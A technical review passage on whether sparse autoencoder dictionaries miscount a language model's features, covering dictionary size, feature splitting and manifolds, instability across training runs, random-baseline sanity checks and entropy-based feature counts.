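To find out how much of a larger dictionary is missing from a smaller one, Bussmann and Leask trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on the stream entering layer 8. They then added each latent from the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent one and measured the change in reconstruction error. A latent that lowers the error carries information the smaller dictionary lacks, while one that raises it probably duplicates information already there.

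| Closest match in the smaller dictionary | Latents | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of 0.7 or less | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Cosine similarity above 0.7 | 879 | 281 | 598 |

By this test, about 43% of the larger dictionary was new. The share depends on the cutoff, which the researchers placed roughly where adding latents starts to do more harm than good. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, the later paper on this method, used a different cutoff, 0.4, for two Gemma Scope dictionaries.

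Bussmann and Leask also pooled dictionaries of different sizes, adding only latents whose cosine similarity to every latent already in the pool was below 0.7. The seven dictionaries of 49,152 latents or fewer have 97,536 latents in total, and a pool of 40,214 reconstructed activations better than the single dictionary of 98,304. However, the pool had an advantage in this comparison, because pooled dictionaries have many more active latents per token. A pooled dictionary of 10,485 latents averaged 110 active latents per token, compared with 44 for an ordinary dictionary of 12,288.

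Larger dictionaries can also combine features into single latents. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. Six latents could describe every colored shape, with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active at a time, so training that rewards sparsity favors them. With 100 colors and 100 shapes, a dictionary could have 10,000 latents for 200 features.

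*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* found signs of such combinations in real dictionaries. Some latents in the larger dictionaries were similar to several latents in a smaller one. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first, it split a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This doesn't settle whether the model has a feature for Einstein, since a later layer could have neurons that respond to exactly this combination.

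### Curved features

Some features, called feature manifolds, vary along a curve or surface instead of a single direction, and an autoencoder can use many latents to represent one of them. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, autoencoders learned to reconstruct points on a circle. Although the circle spans only two dimensions, the loss kept falling slightly as the number of latents rose into the dozens, with each latent covering a shorter arc.

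The paper treats training as a choice of how many latents to give each feature. Let p_i be the frequency of feature i and n_i its number of latents. If the loss on a feature falls as 1/n^β, one more latent for feature i lowers the total loss by about βp_i/n_i^(1+β). At the best allocation, this gain is the same for every feature. If frequencies fall as 1/i^(1+α), then

n_i is proportional to 1/i^((1+α)/(1+β))

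The number of features that get at least one latent grows in proportion to the dictionary's size when β is larger than α. When β is smaller, most of the latents go to the most common features, and the number of features found grows only as the dictionary's size to the power (1+β)/(1+α). For α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, doubling the dictionary's size would increase the number of features found by only 66%.

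One manifold is enough to cause this problem. In a simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed just one latent. A dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features and used the other 97 million or so latents for the manifold.

Nobody knows α or β for a language model, so it is unclear whether real dictionaries behave this way. In the simulation, when the points also varied in their distance from the center, the loss leveled off early and the autoencoders did not divide the manifold into ever smaller pieces. Fine division should produce many latents with almost identical directions, but the Gemma Scope dictionaries contain few. An overcount as extreme as the simulated one therefore seems unlikely in those dictionaries.

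### Differences between training runs

If a dictionary listed the model's features, retraining it from a different random seed should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*) tested this on feed-forward layers. They paired the latents of two dictionaries to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with similarities of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries for Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents each, shared 42% of them, and two for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 each, shared 30%.

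Two dictionaries that share 30% of their latents contain about 223,000 different latents between them, and more runs add to that number. With nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a typical dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other eight. The nine dictionaries therefore had over 100,000 latents that appeared in only one dictionary, which is more than three times the total number of latents in any one of them.

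Dictionaries from different runs differ either because the model has many more features than one dictionary can hold and each run finds a different sample, or because the runs divide up the same features differently. Some unshared latents look like real features that other runs missed. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A short description predicted its activity well, but its similarity to the latent paired with it in the other dictionary was only 0.10.

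Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement in the residual stream. They trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order. Each had 16,384 latents, of which 64 are active per token. A latent counted as reappearing in another run if that run had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The threshold is strict, since the best match in a random set of this size would be about 0.14. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

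Stability depends on the training method. With an L1 penalty and a similar number of active latents, 81% of latents were stable and only 0.3% unstable, but the dictionary explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. Longer training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable latents are different descriptions of the same few dimensions. The dimensions that best captured the unstable directions in one run also captured those in other runs well. In an artificial example of how this could happen, 80 features had unrelated directions in a 32-dimensional space and 20 others lay in a single plane. Different runs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Pooling runs would overcount here, because each run adds new directions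 in the same plane.

Even with a fixed dictionary, it can be unclear which latents should be active. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct inputs equally well but activate different latents on some of them. They also point out that pairs of latents with opposite directions can halve a dictionary's capacity.

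### Rare, absorbed and unexplained features

Small dictionaries lack features that larger ones contain. The 1,536-latent dictionary for GPT-2 has a latent for "make sure". The closest latent in the 768-latent dictionary is for words such as "suggest" and "note", and its cosine similarity to the "make sure" latent is only 0.35. When the "make sure" latent is active, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error rises by twice as much as the larger one's.

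Rare features are the most likely to be missing from a dictionary. If every feature needs one latent, an autoencoder lowers its loss most by learning the most frequent features first. Training data is also a limit, whatever the dictionary's size. A feature active on one token in 100 million occurs only about ten times in a billion tokens, which is very little to learn a direction from.

Absorption also hides features. When a "dog" latent absorbs the "animal" direction, the "animal" latent stays inactive on texts about dogs. If specific latents absorbed every occurrence of the general feature, it would have no latent of its own. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, cites a finding by Chanin and colleagues that changing the dictionary's size or sparsity does not solve the problem.

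Making a description more specific can also turn latents off. *Beyond a Bag of Features* compared the latents active on a noun such as "shovel" with those active on the same word in "yellow shovel". Some of the noun's latents became inactive when the adjective was added, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel and the adjective should only add latents. Active latents are therefore an unreliable list of the properties present, though the model itself may also represent the noun differently in a new context.

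Finally, every dictionary leaves some of the activation unexplained, and this error could contain many more features. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) divide the error into features the dictionary has not learned, dense components that are not sparse features, and errors the autoencoder introduces. They separate these parts by testing how well a linear function of the original activation predicts the error. If the missing features lie in dimensions orthogonal to the learned ones, a linear function can recover them exactly. Errors introduced by the encoder are harder to predict this way because they depend on which latents cross their thresholds.

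Engels and colleagues suggest, based on experiments with simulated errors, that the predictable part consists mostly of unlearned features and dense components, and the rest mostly of errors from the autoencoder. The division is approximate because features in superposition overlap, and a linear function cannot fully separate them. The division also doesn't show how many features are missing, since a few strong features could leave as much variance unexplained as millions of weak or rare ones.

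### Comparisons with random baselines

An autoencoder will produce a dictionary of the requested size even for an untrained model. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. Reproducibility therefore distinguishes trained from untrained models, as cross-talk does, but description scores may not.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model but limited what the autoencoder could learn. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B under three restrictions:

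- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions stayed at their random starting values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each decoder direction could move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting value had to stay at 0.8 or higher.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder directions stayed random, so training could change only the thresholds and the decoder.

With 160 active latents, a soft-frozen autoencoder explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained one. Restricted autoencoders also came close to fully trained ones on three other tests. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on how well a short description predicts when a latent is active, and 0.69 against 0.72 on how well single latents identify known concepts. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on the third test, which replaces latent values to change one fact about a subject without changing others, such as making the model place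 Paris in Japan while still saying its inhabitants speak French.

A minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 still leaves a lot of freedom. Among 73,728 random directions at this width, the one closest to a given feature typically has a similarity of 0.09 to it. Turning that direction towards the feature as far as the rule allows raises the similarity to about 0.67, just below the 0.7 threshold for a match in the studies of training runs. A soft-frozen dictionary can therefore contain rough versions of many real features.

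The fully frozen dictionaries are a cleaner test, and they did clearly worse on some measures. A frozen decoder explained 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on changing facts, against 0.72 to 0.74 with full training. But it could match the trained version on identifying concepts, as when both scored 0.70 with 225 active latents. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general. Good scores on these tests therefore cannot show that each latent corresponds to a separate feature of the model.

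### Tests with known features

Artificial data allows a direct check because the researchers know the true number of features. Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When frequencies varied widely, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. The most frequent 8% of features in this data are each active on more than about 3% of inputs. Stable latents in the GPT-2 dictionaries are active on only 0.44% of tokens on average.

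These conditions are harsher than those in real dictionaries because the features interfere more, but easier because the features are independent. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the typical interference is 0.45 times a feature's strength, about twice the estimate for the Gemma Scope dictionary with 107 active latents. The low recovery rates may not carry over to language models, but they show that a dictionary can have exactly the right size and still contain mostly wrong directions.

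For the less crowded SynthSAEBench benchmark, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend dictionaries of 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of true features, because they expect real dictionaries to have fewer latents than the model has features. One of their measures, uniqueness, is directly relevant to overcounting. To calculate it, they match each latent to its closest true feature and divide the number of different features matched by the number of latents. If each matched feature has two latents, the uniqueness is 0.5.

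Matryoshka autoencoders, which also train smaller portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own, found the best latents on this benchmark despite poor reconstruction. Bal found an even larger gap between reconstruction and feature recovery in a toy model that stored 22 features in 8 dimensions. A TopK dictionary with 4 active latents recovered all 22 features. Raising the number of active latents to 13 made the reconstruction error 34 times lower, but the dictionary then recovered only 11% of the features. With more active latents than dimensions, it could reconstruct the input accurately without finding the right directions.

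### Correct directions that never fire

A latent can have the right decoder direction and still not detect the feature, because the encoder determines when it is active. Bal tested for this by setting the matched latent to zero whenever the feature was present and checking whether the toy model's output changed. In a degraded autoencoder, 17 of the 22 matched latents had no effect, because they were never active when their feature was. In a well-trained one, this was true of only 2.

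Some of these failures come from the matching method. Researchers often ignore the sign of the cosine similarity, so a latent that points in exactly the opposite direction from a feature counts as a perfect match. If the model stores two features in opposite directions, a latent for one also matches the other but is never active for it. Adding or subtracting that latent's direction can still change the second feature. Other latents had suitable directions, but the TopK selection dropped them because other latents had stronger activations.

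Bal used 83 handwritten concepts to run the same test on a published dictionary for GPT-2 small. Only 7 had a matching latent, and one of those latents had no effect. This sample is too small to give a reliable rate for real dictionaries. A few latents were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, so matching each concept on a list to its nearest latent would not give a count of separate features.

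### Effective feature counts

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, replace the number of latents with an effective number based on how much each is used. Let q_i be latent i's share of the total activation over a large sample. The effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ q_i ln q_i)

If 1,000 latents have equal shares, F is 1,000. If one latent has half the total and the other 999 share the rest equally, F falls to 63. F therefore gives little weight to rare and weak latents and none to dead ones.

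In toy models with known structure, F computed from autoencoder activations correlated at 0.94 with values computed from the weights. In the second feed-forward layer of Pythia-70M (layer 1), about 21,000 latents were active in the sample. The paper gives the number of effective features as 5,600 in one place and 10,000 in another. The higher figure fits its statement that this layer has 20 times as many effective features as dimensions. Bereska and colleagues found fewer effective features in the residual stream than in the feed-forward layers.

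Using entropy does not remove the problem of splitting, because F doubles if every latent splits into two that are used equally and never active together. In a test on a small network, F leveled off as dictionaries grew when the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept rising when it was weak. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks under identical settings instead of relying on absolute numbers.

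The other studies give alternative counts that also depend less on the size of a single dictionary. The table puts them side by side.

| What counts as a feature | Where | Latents considered | Count | Per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent that recurs in at least 95% of runs | GPT-2, layer 7 stream | 16,384 | about 8,600 | 11 |
| Pooled latent with no close match in the pool | GPT-2 small, layer 8 stream | 97,536 | 40,214 | 52 |
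| Effective number from entropy | Pythia-70M, feed-forward layer | 21,000 | 5,600 or 10,000 | 11 or 20 |

None of these three counts is an estimate of N. The number of recurring latents could rise with a larger dictionary, even though Paulo and Belrose found that their share falls. The pooled count depends on the cutoff of 0.7 and on which dictionaries are pooled. The entropy-based count settled after about 20,000 samples, so features that appear much less often than once in 20,000 samples barely affect it. All three counts are at least 11 times the number of dimensions, which supports superposition but doesn't indicate how high the total would go.

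### Latents that recur and affect behavior

Defenders of dictionaries can answer that the unstable latents matter least. Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen stable latents from the reconstruction and, separately, four times as many unstable ones. Removing the stable latents did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions. Unstable latents are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens, but the four-to-one ratio more than compensates for that.

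Stable and unstable latents also respond to different kinds of text. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones, and phrases for 4% of unstable latents and 32% of stable ones. Using only the description, GPT-5 correctly identified a latent's group 88% of the time.

Stable latents are enough to build a good dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled several runs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new 16,384-latent dictionary with the directions most likely to recur. After brief training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. This weakens the objection that a dictionary merely reflects its initialization, though the method needs several training runs per dictionary.

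Editing experiments give separate evidence that some latents affect the model's behavior. In Bal's well-trained autoencoder, 20 of the 22 matched latents changed the output when removed. In Gemma 2 2B, fully trained dictionaries worked better for changing facts than dictionaries with frozen directions. But soft-frozen dictionaries did as well as fully trained ones, so a successful edit does not require a feature's exact direction. A successful edit also doesn't show that the latent is a single feature, because moving the stream along a mixture of two features can change both.

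A latent's low impact is only weak evidence that it is not a feature. Learning a rare or weak feature's direction accurately reduces an autoencoder's loss very little, so the learned direction may vary between training runs even if the model represents the feature consistently. Dictionaries are therefore most reliable for common features with large effects, but the total number of features, N, probably depends mostly on rare ones.
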